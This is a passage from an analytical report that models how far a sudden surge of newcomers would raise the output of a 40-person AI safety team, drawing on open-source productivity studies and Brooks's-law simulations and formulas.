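These times don't include recruitment, and AI tools may shorten them. An equal mix of the four kinds of newcomer would average just over three months. A surge of only internal engineers would take half as long, and one that relied on people new to the field would take twice as long.

### Output during and after ramp-up

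The later calculations assume that a newcomer produces 20% of an experienced member's output during ramp-up. Results from METR's contractors suggest 5% to 18% on the first day, at least on small jobs. The reader who imagined a one-month job taking two to six months implied an average of 17% to 50% over that time. A newcomer would average 20% over three months by producing 5% in the first, 15% in the second and 40% in the third.

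An average of 0.2 is a cautious choice. If output climbed steadily from 0.1 to 0.75 over the three months, the average would be above 0.4. With a mentoring load of 0.3, a newcomer at 0.4 would add a net 0.1 staff-months each month, while one at 0.2 would reduce the team's output by 0.1. The lower value makes more sense for a hurried surge, in which some early work will need correcting and some newcomers will wait for access or for answers to questions.

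We assume that after ramp-up a newcomer produces 0.75 as much as an established team member, and doesn't reach parity before the crunch ends. Both Microsoft managers expected people to keep improving well after the third month. DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?*, which covers 16,301 developers, found that among those who didn't use AI, people hired before 2024 merged more pull requests a week than recent hires. Part of the difference may never close. Samuel Albanie credited most of the gap in METR's experiment to familiarity with the code, but noted that METR had presumably also selected its staff for this kind of work. A company hiring in a hurry would select less carefully. This evidence supports a figure below 1, but 0.75 itself is an assumption, and it may be too low for the later months of a year-long crunch.

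The central estimate of ramp-up time is three months, with a range of one to six. At the central values, and leaving out any work lost to coordination, each newcomer reduces the team's output by 0.1 staff-months per month during ramp-up, for a total loss of 0.3 staff-months. The newcomer makes up that loss about 12 days into the fourth month. With a six-month ramp-up, the loss grows to 0.6 staff-months, and the newcomer doesn't make it up until late in the seventh month, after a six-month crunch has ended.

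## How much output does a team lose to coordination as it grows?

If coordination takes up more of each person's week as a team grows, even 15 fully trained newcomers will add less than 15 people's work. Nobody appears to have measured the loss in a safety team. The best figures come from open-source software projects, whose code is public and open to changes from outsiders. GitHub, the main website for these projects, records who made each change and when.

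### A rule from 201 projects

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights*, compared 201 open-source projects, which had more than 100,000 developers between them. Most projects on GitHub are tiny, so a simple random sample would have contained few large teams. The researchers instead sorted projects into ten size ranges, from 2 people to 1,711, drew 28 from each, and removed copies and anything that wasn't software. They split each project's history into 42-week periods and counted everyone who changed code in a period as a team member, which gave 1,188 observations.

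The researchers measured output in eight ways. The simplest was the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes. Others were counts of the lines, characters or functions changed, or estimates of how complicated the changes were. By all eight measures, output per person was lower in larger teams. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, those with twice as many people had 22 to 30 percent lower output per person.

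When a team doubles, each person produces 0.78 or 0.70 times as much as before, so total output is 1.56 or 1.40 times what it was. If every doubling has the same effect, total output grows as team size to some power *b*, where 2 to the power *b* equals 1.56 or 1.40, so *b* is 0.64 or 0.49. A team that goes from 40 people to 55 is 1.375 times as large, and 1.375 raised to those powers is 1.23 or 1.17. Adding 15 fully trained people would therefore raise output by about 17 to 23 percent, while headcount would rise by 37.5 percent.

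The team of 40 would go from 40 staff-months of output a month to about 47 or 49, so each of the 15 new people would add between 0.45 and 0.6. Under this rule, another trained person always adds some output, however large the team, which is not true under a rule based on the number of pairs of people. If the rule is right, hiring can reduce a team's output only through the time spent teaching new people.

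The rule describes an average and would predict a single team's output badly. Team size explained only 2 to 11 percent of the variation in output per person, which differed by a factor of up to 10,000 among small teams. The step from 40 to 55 people also falls inside one of the ten size ranges, and that range contained 27 projects, so its estimate depends mostly on a line fitted to much smaller and much larger teams.

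### What the pattern of collaboration explains

Gote and colleagues also recorded who edited whose code. Someone who changes a colleague's line has to understand it first and may need to ask about it, so *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats the density of these editing links between developers as a stand-in for coordination overhead.

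Output per person was higher in teams whose members edited the code of more colleagues, and lower in teams where a larger share of all edits were to other people's code. If Gote and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with about 10 percent fewer commits and 21 percent fewer changed lines of code per person. A surge of newcomers would probably raise the share, since they would have written none of the existing code. With both features included, the calculation explained between a third and a half of the variation.

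In Gote and colleagues' figures, the loss of output in larger teams grows when they hold the pattern of collaboration constant. The pattern helps explain why some teams get more done than others, but this result doesn't support their conclusion that it can explain the loss. When they leave out the two features, doubling a team goes with a fall of only 13 to 21 percent in output per person, and the 15 newcomers would raise the team's output by 23 to 29 percent. The loss probably looks smaller then because people in larger teams edit more colleagues' code, which goes with higher output and offsets part of the loss.

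For a team going from 40 to 55 people, the fall of 22 to 30 percent is the safer assumption. A real team's pattern of collaboration would change as it grew, which supports using the smaller loss. But the number of colleagues whose code each person edits levels off at around 50 people, so this team would get little more benefit from that change.

### The case for growing returns

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) had found the opposite eight years earlier in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, a study of 164 open-source projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They compared the number of commits in each five-day period with the number of people active in that period. On average, output grew as the number of active people to the power 4/3, so twice as many people produced 2.5 times as much. At that rate, going from 40 people to 55 would raise output by 53 percent.

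Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations. One person's work can prompt others to fix its bugs or build on its new features. Also, a few people make most of the contributions to these projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. This second effect would help a company less, because its staff presumably differ less than volunteers in how much they contribute. The researchers acknowledged that their sample consisted of successful projects. Counting only the people active in the same five days may also inflate the result. When a release is due, more people turn up and each of them does more, so all the extra work looks like an effect of group size.

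Three of Gote's co-authors disputed this finding in an earlier study of 58 projects, where output per person fell as teams grew. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two studies had measured different things. Their critics had picked popular projects with more than 50 developers, whereas 134 of the 164 projects in the original study had fewer than 50. The critics also counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output by the number of characters changed, which gives little weight to a small but vital security fix.

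That last choice has a large effect. By the critics' figures, as Maillart and Sornette report them, doubling the team was associated with 15 percent fewer commits per person active that week, but 41 percent fewer per person active in the previous 295 days. A large open-source project may have hundreds of members who fixed one thing and left, which lowers the average without taking much of anyone's time. Gote and colleagues also counted them as full members, so their rule may overstate the loss in a company, where everyone comes to work each week.

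Maillart and Sornette concluded that their result holds only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time. Beyond that, they found that output grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. Even by their account, adding 15 people to a team of 40 would raise output by about 37.5 percent, and there is little support for expecting 53 percent.

Gote and colleagues also blamed the choice of projects. In small teams, people edit code from more colleagues as the team grows, and output per person tends to rise with this collaboration. A sample of mostly small projects can therefore show higher output per person in larger teams, even if larger teams do worse than smaller ones with the same amount of collaboration.

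Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. They found growing returns in 55 of the critics' 58 projects using Sornette's method, and shrinking returns in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample using the critics' method. The choice of projects explained only a small part of the disagreement.

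Both methods had flaws that biased them toward the results their users reported. Sornette's group had averaged only the results that passed a strict test of statistical significance, which removed many cases where extra people added almost nothing. Without that filter, the number of projects with shrinking returns rose from 4 to 30, out of 206. The critics had included each project's first days on GitHub, when a developer may upload months of earlier work at once, making a tiny team look extremely productive. When Gut and Goldman left out the first 330 days, the number of projects with growing returns rose from 29 of 217 to 76 of 207. Even after both corrections, the two methods gave very different answers for the same projects.

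Company data are more relevant but inconclusive. Gut and Goldman summarize a study of industry projects by Lavazza and colleagues, who discarded more than half of their records because of poor quality. In most of the remaining cases, they could establish neither increasing nor decreasing returns to scale.

### Repeating the Gote study with other tools

The programs researchers use to extract the history of GitHub projects differ in what they count. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the central analysis with four of these programs. Because of computing limits, they tested only ten of the 201 projects and three measures of output: commits, functions changed, and Halstead effort, which uses the number and variety of symbols in the code to estimate the mental work behind a change.

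Larger teams had lower output per person with every tool and on every measure, but the size of the loss varied considerably. For commits, the results were close to those in the original data for the same ten projects. The loss was roughly two to three times as steep for the other two measures, and larger teams produced slightly less in total than smaller ones when output was measured by Halstead effort.

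| Basis for the estimate | Power of team size | Change in output, 40 to 55 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues, average project | 1.33 | +53% |
| Output in proportion to people | 1 | +37.5% |
| Gote and colleagues, team size alone | 0.66 to 0.80 | +23% to +29% |
| Gote's rule, similar collaboration | 0.49 to 0.64 | +17% to +23% |
| Hoess and colleagues, commits | 0.46 to 0.54 | +16% to +19% |
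| Same replication, functions | 0.05 to 0.10 | +2% to +3% |
| Same replication, Halstead effort | −0.21 to −0.03 | −6% to −1% |

The tools are probably not the main cause of the steeper results, because one of the four was the tool that Gote had used, and it also gave much steeper losses than the original data. Part of the original code for calculating the measures was missing, so Hoess and colleagues rebuilt it with help from one of its authors, and their version may differ from the original. The replication is good evidence that the loss exists, but it covers only ten projects, too few to give a reliable estimate of the loss's size.

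The findings about collaboration held up less well. In three of the tools, people who worked with code from more colleagues had higher output, as in the original study. In the fourth, the relationship was reversed, probably because that tool records only that two people worked on the same file, not who edited whose code.

For a team of 40, the rise of 17 to 23 percent seems a reasonable cautious estimate. It is well below proportional growth, which is the most that even the optimists still expect from a team this size. The near-zero figures make a lower central estimate harder to rule out, but they don't justify one because they come from a small sample and rebuilt code.

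### When many people arrive at once

These studies compare teams that already differ in size. None follows a team of 40 as it takes on 15 people in a month. Large projects also often have older, more complicated code and more users who would notice a mistake, so some of the lost output that seems to come from team size may come from these differences instead.

The counts also include people who are still learning, so part of the measured loss is ramp-up and teaching. An estimate that subtracts those separately may count them twice. Volunteers choose their own tasks and may avoid those that need a lot of discussion. Employees can't do that as easily, which would make the loss larger in a company. But open-source projects also have many occasional contributors, which suggests the loss in a company would be smaller. Gote and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to companies'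 private projects.

GitHub projects often get a sudden influx of newcomers when they appear on the site's list of trending projects. Maldeniya, Budak and colleagues (2020), in *Herding a Deluge of Good Samaritans*, followed about 1,100 such cases and compared them with similar projects that had not appeared there. The total amount of work rose substantially, but most newcomers contributed little and soon left. The original members did less development and spent more time answering requests and reviewing newcomers' work, and they still fell behind. Maldeniya and colleagues had predicted this shift from research on fast-growing companies, where long-serving staff take on more management. A company would choose its newcomers and expect them to stay, so it should get more from each of them, but somebody would still have to review their work.

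OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used to encrypt its traffic, expanded more deliberately after an emergency. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in its code. The project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations, but new funding soon paid for four full-time developers. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, found that large changes to the code began only in February 2015, ten months after the disclosure. The project had spent the time building the team, writing policies and planning. By the end of 2016 it was making three times as many commits a month as before and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

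Most crunches would be over within ten months. A frontier safety team would start with working policies and full-time staff, so it shouldn't need nearly as long. But even with money and a clear emergency, the OpenSSL team still had to agree on how to work before starting on the main repairs.

### Does a team have to start again?

*A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (Gren, 2019) bases an argument about such agreements on the psychologist Susan Wheelan's account of how groups develop. In a new group, people depend on the leader and worry about whether they belong. Once they feel safer, they argue about goals and roles. If they settle those arguments, they come to trust one another and divide the work by skill. They can then give most of their attention to the work.

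Gren argues that new members push a group back towards its beginning, because they don't know its unwritten rules and their arrival reopens questions about who does what. Existing members lose time to working through these problems as well as to teaching. A team under time pressure may not be able to speed this up, because people learn unwritten rules mainly by working together. Gren expects newcomers who already know much of the team to fit in faster, which would favour former fellows and close colleagues over equally able strangers.

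The evidence for this is indirect. Wheelan developed a questionnaire that measures how far a group has progressed, and groups with high scores tend to finish projects faster. Intensive-care teams with high scores also tend to have more patients survive. These are correlations, and success could just as easily be making the groups more cohesive. They also don't show how far an established group falls back when someone joins, or for how long. Gren had no data on teams that added people late and called for studies to collect it.

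It is also unclear how the idea applies to 40 people. Gren cites research in which groups of about eight worked best, so a team of 40 would probably consist of around five groups. Spreading 15 newcomers evenly would put three in each group and could unsettle all five. Placing them in two new groups would leave the old ones intact, but the new groups would begin at the first stage and have no experienced members to learn from. The lost output has not been measured for either choice, so the argument only suggests that a sudden surge would add somewhat less than comparisons between settled teams imply.

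## What have earlier models of adding people late found?

Since the 1980s, researchers have combined ramp-up, teaching and coordination in models of software projects. In the best-known simulation, hiring late made a project finish sooner but cost more. In simpler models, extra people can help or harm a project, depending mostly on how much time communication takes. The modellers usually just assumed a value for that.

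### A simulated software project

*On the portability of quantitative software estimation models* (Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, 1988) describes a simulation built from published findings and 27 interviews with project managers at five organisations. It separates new staff from experienced staff, and new hires move to the experienced group as they learn the work. According to *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, a later study that adapted the model, new staff complete half a task a day and experienced staff complete one. Experienced staff train the new ones, which leaves them less time for their own work. The model also includes a mentoring cap based on management's judgement.

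As the project falls behind, the simulated manager works out how many more people it would take to finish on time, then hires some or all of them. The share depends on the manager's willingness to change the workforce, a number between 0 and 1. If a team has 8 people and needs 12, a willingness of 0.5 brings it to 10, and the manager sets a later completion date to make up for the 2 people not hired.

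In Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model, managers become less willing to hire as the end of a project approaches. They took their standard policy from a computer manufacturer. If hiring takes 40 working days and learning the work takes another 80, a manager following this policy becomes reluctant to hire with 180 working days left and stops hiring with 36 left. They took a bolder policy from a growing consulting firm, which could always use its new people on the next job. Its managers ignored learning time and became reluctant only with 60 working days left. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick ran both policies on the same imaginary project of 64,000 lines of code, along with a third that kept staff numbers fixed after the initial hiring.

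| Policy | Duration (days) | Cost (staff-days) | Average team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed staff | 488 | 3,559 | 7.3 |
| Standard | 430 | 3,795 | 8.8 |
| Late hiring | 373 | 4,322 | 11.6 |

Contrary to Brooks's law, the project finished 115 days sooner with late hiring than with fixed staff, though it used 763 more staff-days. One likely reason is that newcomers in this model do half an experienced person's work from the first day. With the values chosen earlier for a safety team, newcomers would at first reduce the team's total output.

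In another experiment with this model, everyone worked only half-time on the project, so the team needed twice as many people, and the cost rose by 22 percent. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick attributed about nine-tenths of the increase to extra communication and one-tenth to training. A company that borrows people for half their week during a crunch should expect a similar increase, because half-time workers need as much teaching as full-time ones.

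*A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) later used the model and found that, in simulated projects, the rates at which people leave, join and learn the work can raise cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. This range includes the effect of people leaving, so it would overstate how much a surge adds to cost and duration in a team that keeps its staff.

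The model has been tested more than most of its kind. The managers who took part agreed that its structure resembled their projects, and it reproduced familiar patterns, such as projects that seem 90 percent finished for a very long time. Five case studies followed, all at organisations that had not contributed to it. But the model has only two fixed levels of output, so new staff don't improve gradually. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* replaced those levels with a learning curve, on which a team whose members had 0.2 years of relevant experience would produce 52 percent as much as one whose members had 1.5 years, close to the original figure of half.

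### A small model for teaching

Several people have demonstrated Brooks's law with a much smaller model, which probably comes from Raymond Madachy of the University of Southern California. *Software Process Concurrence* lists a public "reference model of the Brooks's Law mechanics" among his simulations. In the usual version, a newcomer takes 20 days to become experienced and uses a quarter of an experienced person's time until then. Newcomers work at 0.8 times a nominal rate and experienced people at 1.2 times.

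McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes* sets this model as a student assignment. Three experienced people start a job of 500 function points, a measure of how much a program does, at a nominal rate of 0.3 points per person per day. Communication reduces the team's output by a percentage equal to the square of the number of people, which is 9 percent for three people. On day 100, when the project is clearly going to be late, the manager adds either two or five people. The assignment leaves students to work out the results. The results below assume that every newcomer becomes experienced after exactly 20 days, and they include three and six newcomers for comparison.

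| Newcomers on day 100 | Day the project ends | Function points completed in the next 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 509 | 98 |
| 2 | 402 | 129 |
| 3 | 396 | 130 |
| 5 | 495 | 96 |
| 6 | 760 | 57 |

With the assignment's numbers, the project ends later only if six or more people join, although the assignment tells students to expect Brooks's law. Adding five people ends the project two weeks sooner. But the enlarged team needs 140 days from their arrival to catch up with what the original three would have done alone, so with a deadline 100 days away, adding the five would slightly reduce the work done by then.

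Teaching has little to do with this limit. A newcomer who is still learning produces 0.8 units of work, and teaching them reduces an experienced person's output by only 0.3 units. Communication takes up 9 percent of the output of a team of three, 64 percent for a team of eight, and all of it for a team of ten. This communication term is naive, according to the assignment itself.

Smallshire's *Predictive Models of Development Teams and the Systems They Build* used the same learning and teaching values with a much lower communication overhead. His 20 people also had 500 function points to complete, at a nominal rate of 0.1 points per person per day. They needed 215 days if neither teaching nor communication took any time, 220 with teaching and 286 with both. Adding five people on day 110 shortened the project to 283 days, while adding ten lengthened it to 307. In other runs, which seem to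 represent 0, 5, 10 and 15 newcomers, the project took 288, 287, 301 and 329 days and used 5,760, 6,625, 7,900 and 9,865 staff-days. Almeida posted another version of the model, *Clone of Clone of Brooks' Law*, in which the project takes longer once more than 11 people join.

Smallshire's increase from 220 days to 286 implies that communication takes 23 percent of a 20-person team's output. If that percentage grows with the square of team size, as in McGill's version, McGill's coefficient for communication loss is about 17 times Smallshire's. With Smallshire's coefficient, a team of fully trained people would produce the most at about 24 members. Adding ten people to the team of 20 would therefore have been too many on the first day as well as on day 110, so Smallshire's result has more to do with team size than with lateness.

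The same calculation would leave a team of 40 with about 8 percent of its potential output. That is implausible, since many real teams are that size, and it is far worse than the open-source comparisons suggest. Smallshire's program stopped with an error when the staff reached 34.9, and he used this to warn against extrapolating beyond reasonable bounds. His thresholds therefore can't be used for a safety team of 40.

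### Formulas for the best number

Simulations have many parts, and some writers prefer a single formula. Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law*, a blog post by the software researcher Derek Jones, asks when one newcomer repays the cost of training. The newcomer does so if

time left after training > effort spent on training ÷ newcomer's output per unit of time.

With the values used earlier for a safety team, training a newcomer takes 30% of an experienced member's time for three months, or 0.9 staff-months. The newcomer then produces 0.75 staff-months of work a month, which makes up for the training in another 1.2 months (0.9 / 0.75). The newcomer must therefore arrive at least 4.2 months before the deadline to avoid reducing the team's total output. This figure rests on Derek Jones's assumption that newcomers contribute nothing during training. Counting their output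 in that time lowers it to the roughly 3.4 months found earlier.

This formula gives no best number of newcomers. It treats each one separately, so if one makes up for the time spent on training, a hundred would too. Derek Jones suspected that many simultaneous arrivals could bring a project to a halt as people waited for one another, but he didn't include this effect. He also looked for data on how much time training takes in software projects and found none. A reader suggested limiting the lost time by sending all the newcomers' questions to one experienced person who knows the whole project, so that the others can work undisturbed.

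A formula that John D. Cook discusses on his blog, building on a conference talk by the programmer Kevlin Henney, does have a best number. If one person would need a time *W* to do a job, *n* people need

*t* = *W*[1 − *p*(*n* − 1)/*n* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2].

Here *p* is the share of the work that people can do in parallel, and *k* is the time added by each pair of people who communicate. When *k* is zero, adding a person never slows the job down, but the gain can be small. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, going from 40 people to 55 shortens the job by only 5 percent. If all the work can happen in parallel, the same increase shortens it by 27 percent.

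With a positive *k*, the time is shortest when the time saved by dividing the work further equals the time added by the extra pairs. For all but the smallest teams, this happens when *n* is close to the cube root of *p*/*k*, so cutting *k* to an eighth only doubles the best team size. The formula describes a team that starts together, so it leaves out late arrivals and the time spent teaching them. Cook doubted that communication is the main drawback of adding people. He thought that people mostly make work for one another, and that better communication would hardly help with that.

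Gunther (2007), in *Modeling the Mythical Man-Month*, applied a law that he had developed for computers with many processors. In its usual form, the output of *n* people, relative to one, is

*n* / [1 + *a*(*n* − 1) + *bn*(*n* − 1)],

where *a* represents time spent waiting or in group meetings and *b* the cost of conversations between pairs. Output is highest when *n* equals the square root of (1 − *a*)/*b*. For conversations that take up about 15 minutes of each hour, Gunther got a best team size of between two and three programmers.

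Gunther's formula gives a square root because it allows many pairs to talk at once, which is more realistic for a team of 40. Cook's gives a cube root because it treats every pair's conversation as a delay to the whole job, as if only one pair could talk at a time. Neither author used data to estimate how much a conversation delays the work, so the formulas can't show whether the best size is 10 people or 100.

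### Is Brooks's law a forecast?

*Brooks' Law Revisited* (Hsia, Hsu and Kung, 1999) tested the law on simulated projects with many different arrangements of tasks. Adding people always raised the cost, but it delayed the project only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence.

Madachy shows how the order of tasks limits the use of extra people. In his example, a team builds a website where employees can manage their personnel records. When the team has defined 30 percent of the system, only 11 percent of the design work can begin, and at 60 percent, only 37 percent can. Extra designers who arrive early would have little to do, however quickly they learned. More of the work can proceed in parallel if the team begins with a suitable basic structure. Translating an existing program into another language is even easier to divide, because each person can take a piece and only the final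 assembly has to wait. Madachy acknowledges that he needed more data from real projects to establish how much work becomes available at each point.

Another simulation suggests that adding people late may neither help nor hurt much. Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, modelled eight developers on a project that was on course to take 24 months instead of the planned 12. Deciding after the eighth month to hire four more shortened the project only slightly, and doubling the team saved only one more month. These gains are surprisingly small, since more than a year of work remained and the model doesn't seem to count the time experienced staff spend teaching newcomers. The researchers suspected "some constraining force" but didn't identify it.

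McConnell objected that managers can't tell from experience whether newcomers delayed a project, because nobody knows when the original team would have finished. In his example, a team plans a 12-month project, adds two people in month 11, sets a new date of month 14 and finishes in month 16. The developers blame the newcomers. But the average business software project in a survey he cites overran its schedule by 120 percent, and at that rate a 12-month plan would take more than 26 months. He argued that adding people eventually becomes harmful in every project, but only in the last phase. Teams with good records and designs can safely add people later than others because they know how much work remains and can divide it more easily.

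Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), called Brooks's law a description of bad management. He argued that a competent manager can use extra staff to speed up a project, and cited a survey of published studies and cost models in which more staff could shorten a well-estimated schedule by at most 25 percent. An eight-month job could then be done in six months, but not five, however many people worked on it. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's late-hiring run was 24 percent shorter than their run with fixed staff, just within this limit. Meyer's figure applies to projects whose managers can plan for the larger team, so people who join partway through would presumably save less time.

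In data from the estimation firm QSM, large teams generally took no longer than average, but their software had more defects. They also cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times for one of a million. A safety team that adds many people at once could likewise meet its deadline but produce worse tests, and comparing completion dates wouldn't reveal the problem.

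Brooks had an answer to most of these objections. His original essay already included the condition that Hsia and colleagues tested. *The miserable mathematics of the man month* (Paul M. Jones, 2010) quotes him as writing that a project's duration depends on its sequential constraints, and its maximum staff on the number of independent subtasks. According to Caulfield and colleagues, he still defended the law twenty years later as the "best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", meant to stop managers from "blindly making the instinctive fix". McConnell's evidence partly supports using the law this way. If most managers can't tell how close a project is to completion, they also can't tell whether it has reached the phase when adding people does harm.

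In a passage reproduced in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, Brooks warned that managers who have already added people will be very strongly tempted to add still more after another missed date. He thought that keeping the original three people in his example and setting a later date would produce a better product sooner than adding more people would. That is sensible advice for an ordinary project, but for a safety team in a crunch, the alternative to a surge may be to leave some of the work undone. Most of this debate doesn't consider that choice.

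### A fixed job and a movable date

Apart from Derek Jones's inequality, these models start with a fixed amount of work and calculate when the team will finish it. A crunch fixes the date instead, which makes late hiring look worse, because newcomers would do much of their best work after the deadline. In the McGill example, five newcomers help a project that has 400 days left and slightly harm one due in 100 days.

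The models also treat units of work as interchangeable and newcomers as all learning at the same rate. These simplifications are reasonable for routine programming but fit research less well, since one person's result may change what everyone else should do.

All the evidence behind the models comes from software. Brooks's 1995 edition describes a model by Richard Stutzke that counts the time mentors lose. Stutzke compared it with a real project that doubled its staff after falling behind and still met its original date. That comparison and the case studies of Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model are encouraging evidence that such models can describe real projects. But nobody appears to have tested any of them on a research team, or on a group of 40 that grew by a third within a few weeks. The teaching model and the formulas by Cook and Gunther are demonstrations with chosen inputs, so their structure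 is useful for a safety team but their best numbers are not.

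## How many newcomers does a simple model give for a team of 40?

The formula below combines ramp-up, teaching and coordination to estimate the net gain by a fixed date. It is an illustration that uses the values chosen earlier for teaching and ramp-up and adds three new assumptions. Nobody has tested it on a real team.

### One newcomer, before coordination

Suppose every newcomer starts on the first day of a six-month crunch. As calculated earlier, each reduces the team's output by a net 0.3 staff-months over a three-month ramp-up.

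In the other three months, each newcomer produces 0.75 staff-months a month but still needs an experienced member to check results and settle priorities. The first new assumption is that this supervision takes four hours of a 40-hour week, or 0.1 staff-months a month. The newcomer then adds a net 0.65 staff-months a month, or 1.95 over the three months. Subtracting the 0.3 lost during ramp-up leaves 1.65 staff-months.

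### The cost of more pairs

The second new assumption is that each pair of people on the team spends 0.005 staff-months a month keeping their work compatible. With a 160-hour month, that is 48 minutes per pair, or 24 minutes for each person in it. A team of 40 has 780 pairs, which together spend 3.9 staff-months a month. That is about 10 percent of the team's time, or roughly four hours a week for each member. The 10 percent is a guess for a close-knit team.

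Each newcomer forms a pair with each of the 40 experienced members and with every other newcomer. Fifteen newcomers add 600 pairs with experienced members and 105 among themselves. The number of pairs nearly doubles, from 780 to 1,485, while headcount rises by 37.5%. Over six months, the 705 new pairs take up 21.15 staff-months.

The net gain from *N* newcomers is what they bring before coordination, minus the cost of the new pairs:

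*G*(*N*) = *N*[(*q* − *m*)*R* + (*p* − *s*)(*T* − *R*)] − *kT*[*NS* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2]

| Letter | Meaning | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | Experienced members | 40 | Rough outside estimates of team size |
| *T* | Months until the crunch ends | 6 | Assumed |
| *R* | Ramp-up time in months | 3 | Borrowed from software teams |
| *q* | Newcomer's output during ramp-up | 0.2 | Assumed, with weak support from METR's contractors |
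| *p* | Newcomer's output after ramp-up | 0.75 | Assumed |
| *m* | Mentoring load | 0.3 | Midpoint of a rough range |
| *s* | Supervision after ramp-up | 0.1 | Assumed |
| *k* | Monthly cost per pair, in staff-months | 0.005 | Assumed |
| *h* | Share of experienced time available for teaching | 0.3 | Assumed |

The last letter is the third new assumption and sets the mentoring cap, *hS*/*m*. With these values, the cap limits *N* to 40.

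### The result

With the central values, one newcomer brings 1.65 staff-months before coordination, and coordinating with the 40 experienced members costs 1.2. That leaves 0.45 for the first newcomer. Each later one also has to coordinate with the newcomers already there, which costs another 0.03 staff-months for each of them. The formula reduces to

*G*(*N*) = 0.45*N* − 0.015*N*(*N* − 1).

| Newcomers | Contribution before coordination | Cost of new pairs | Net gain |
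|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 8.25 | 6.3 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 13.35 | 3.15 |
| 15 | 24.75 | 21.15 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 33 | 29.7 | 3.3 |
| 31 | 51.15 | 51.15 | 0 |
| 40 | 66 | 71.4 | −5.4 |

The best number is 15 or 16, because the sixteenth newcomer adds nothing. But the gain is only 3.6 staff-months, or 1.5 percent of the 240 staff-months that forty people work in half a year. The original team would add about as much by working two more days.

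Coordination uses up 85 percent of what the 15 newcomers contribute. The team is also behind where it would have been without them for most of the crunch. During ramp-up, it loses about 5 staff-months a month to teaching and coordination, so it is 15 staff-months behind at the halfway point. It then gains about 6.2 staff-months a month and catches up about two and a half weeks before the end. A manager who reviewed the surge in the fourth month would see a large loss and might reasonably cancel it, just as the newcomers were starting to make up for the time spent on them.

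The break-even number is 31 and the mentoring cap is 40, so a company that hired as many people as it could mentor would double the team and lose 5.4 staff-months. This mistake would be easy to make, because a shortage of mentors is obvious, while time lost to coordination is spread across everyone's week and harder to notice. Managers also seem inclined to add people under pressure. McConnell cites a British study in which about half the managers of badly overrunning software projects had tried to rescue them by adding staff.

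### How close is the best number to zero?

The first newcomer adds only 0.45 staff-months, so a fairly small change in one input can eliminate the gain. If the first newcomer produces no net gain, no larger number will either, because each additional newcomer takes more time to coordinate than the last. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | First newcomer adds nothing at | A more favourable value | Best number at that value |
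|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up time | 3 months | 3.6 months | 2 months | 40 (the mentoring cap) |
| Mentoring load | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 25 or 26 |
| Output after ramp-up | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 30 or 31 |
| Output during ramp-up | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 35 or 36 |
| Later supervision | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 25 or 26 |

The thresholds for ramp-up time and mentoring load are well within the ranges that seemed plausible earlier, one to six months and 0.1 to 0.5. Ramp-up time matters most, since three more weeks would reduce the best number of newcomers to zero. Each extra week lowers that number by nearly six, and each extra 0.01 of mentoring load lowers it by one.

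Several inputs could also be wrong in the same direction. If ramp-up time and mentoring load were each 10 percent higher and later output 10 percent lower, a newcomer would add 1.12 staff-months before subtracting coordination time. Coordinating with the experienced members would take 1.2 staff-months, so the best number of newcomers would be zero. If all three inputs were 10 percent better instead, the best number would be 34. Nobody knows these inputs to within 10 percent, so the formula gives a range that includes zero, and 15 is the result of using the middle of rough guesses.

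The range narrows if the company knows whom it would hire. An engineer from the same company, with a ramp-up of six weeks, would add 2.8 staff-months before accounting for coordination. Forty such engineers would reach the mentoring cap and add almost 40 staff-months, 11 times the gain in the central case. The team would lose 1.8 staff-months by hiring one person new to the field with a ramp-up of six months. Both cases leave the other inputs unchanged, which probably understates the engineer's contribution, since the engineer may also need less teaching. A company with a choice would do better to decide whom to take before deciding how many.

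The model would give a much larger number for ordinary software work. With the output, teaching load and 20-day ramp-up from McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development*, each newcomer would add 5.4 staff-months before subtracting time lost to coordination, and the team should take as many newcomers as it could mentor, which would then be 48. The small gain in the central case therefore comes largely from assuming that safety work takes months to learn.

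The formula also treats all newcomers as equally good. A reader of Cook's *Optimal team size* (2016) commented that employers usually hire the best-suited person first and less suitable people after that. If the first newcomer's later output is 0.75 and each additional newcomer's is 0.01 lower than the one before, the best number falls from 15 or 16 to 8, and the gain falls from 3.6 staff-months to 1.9. Output could easily decline this much from one newcomer to the next if a surge used up its list of known candidates.

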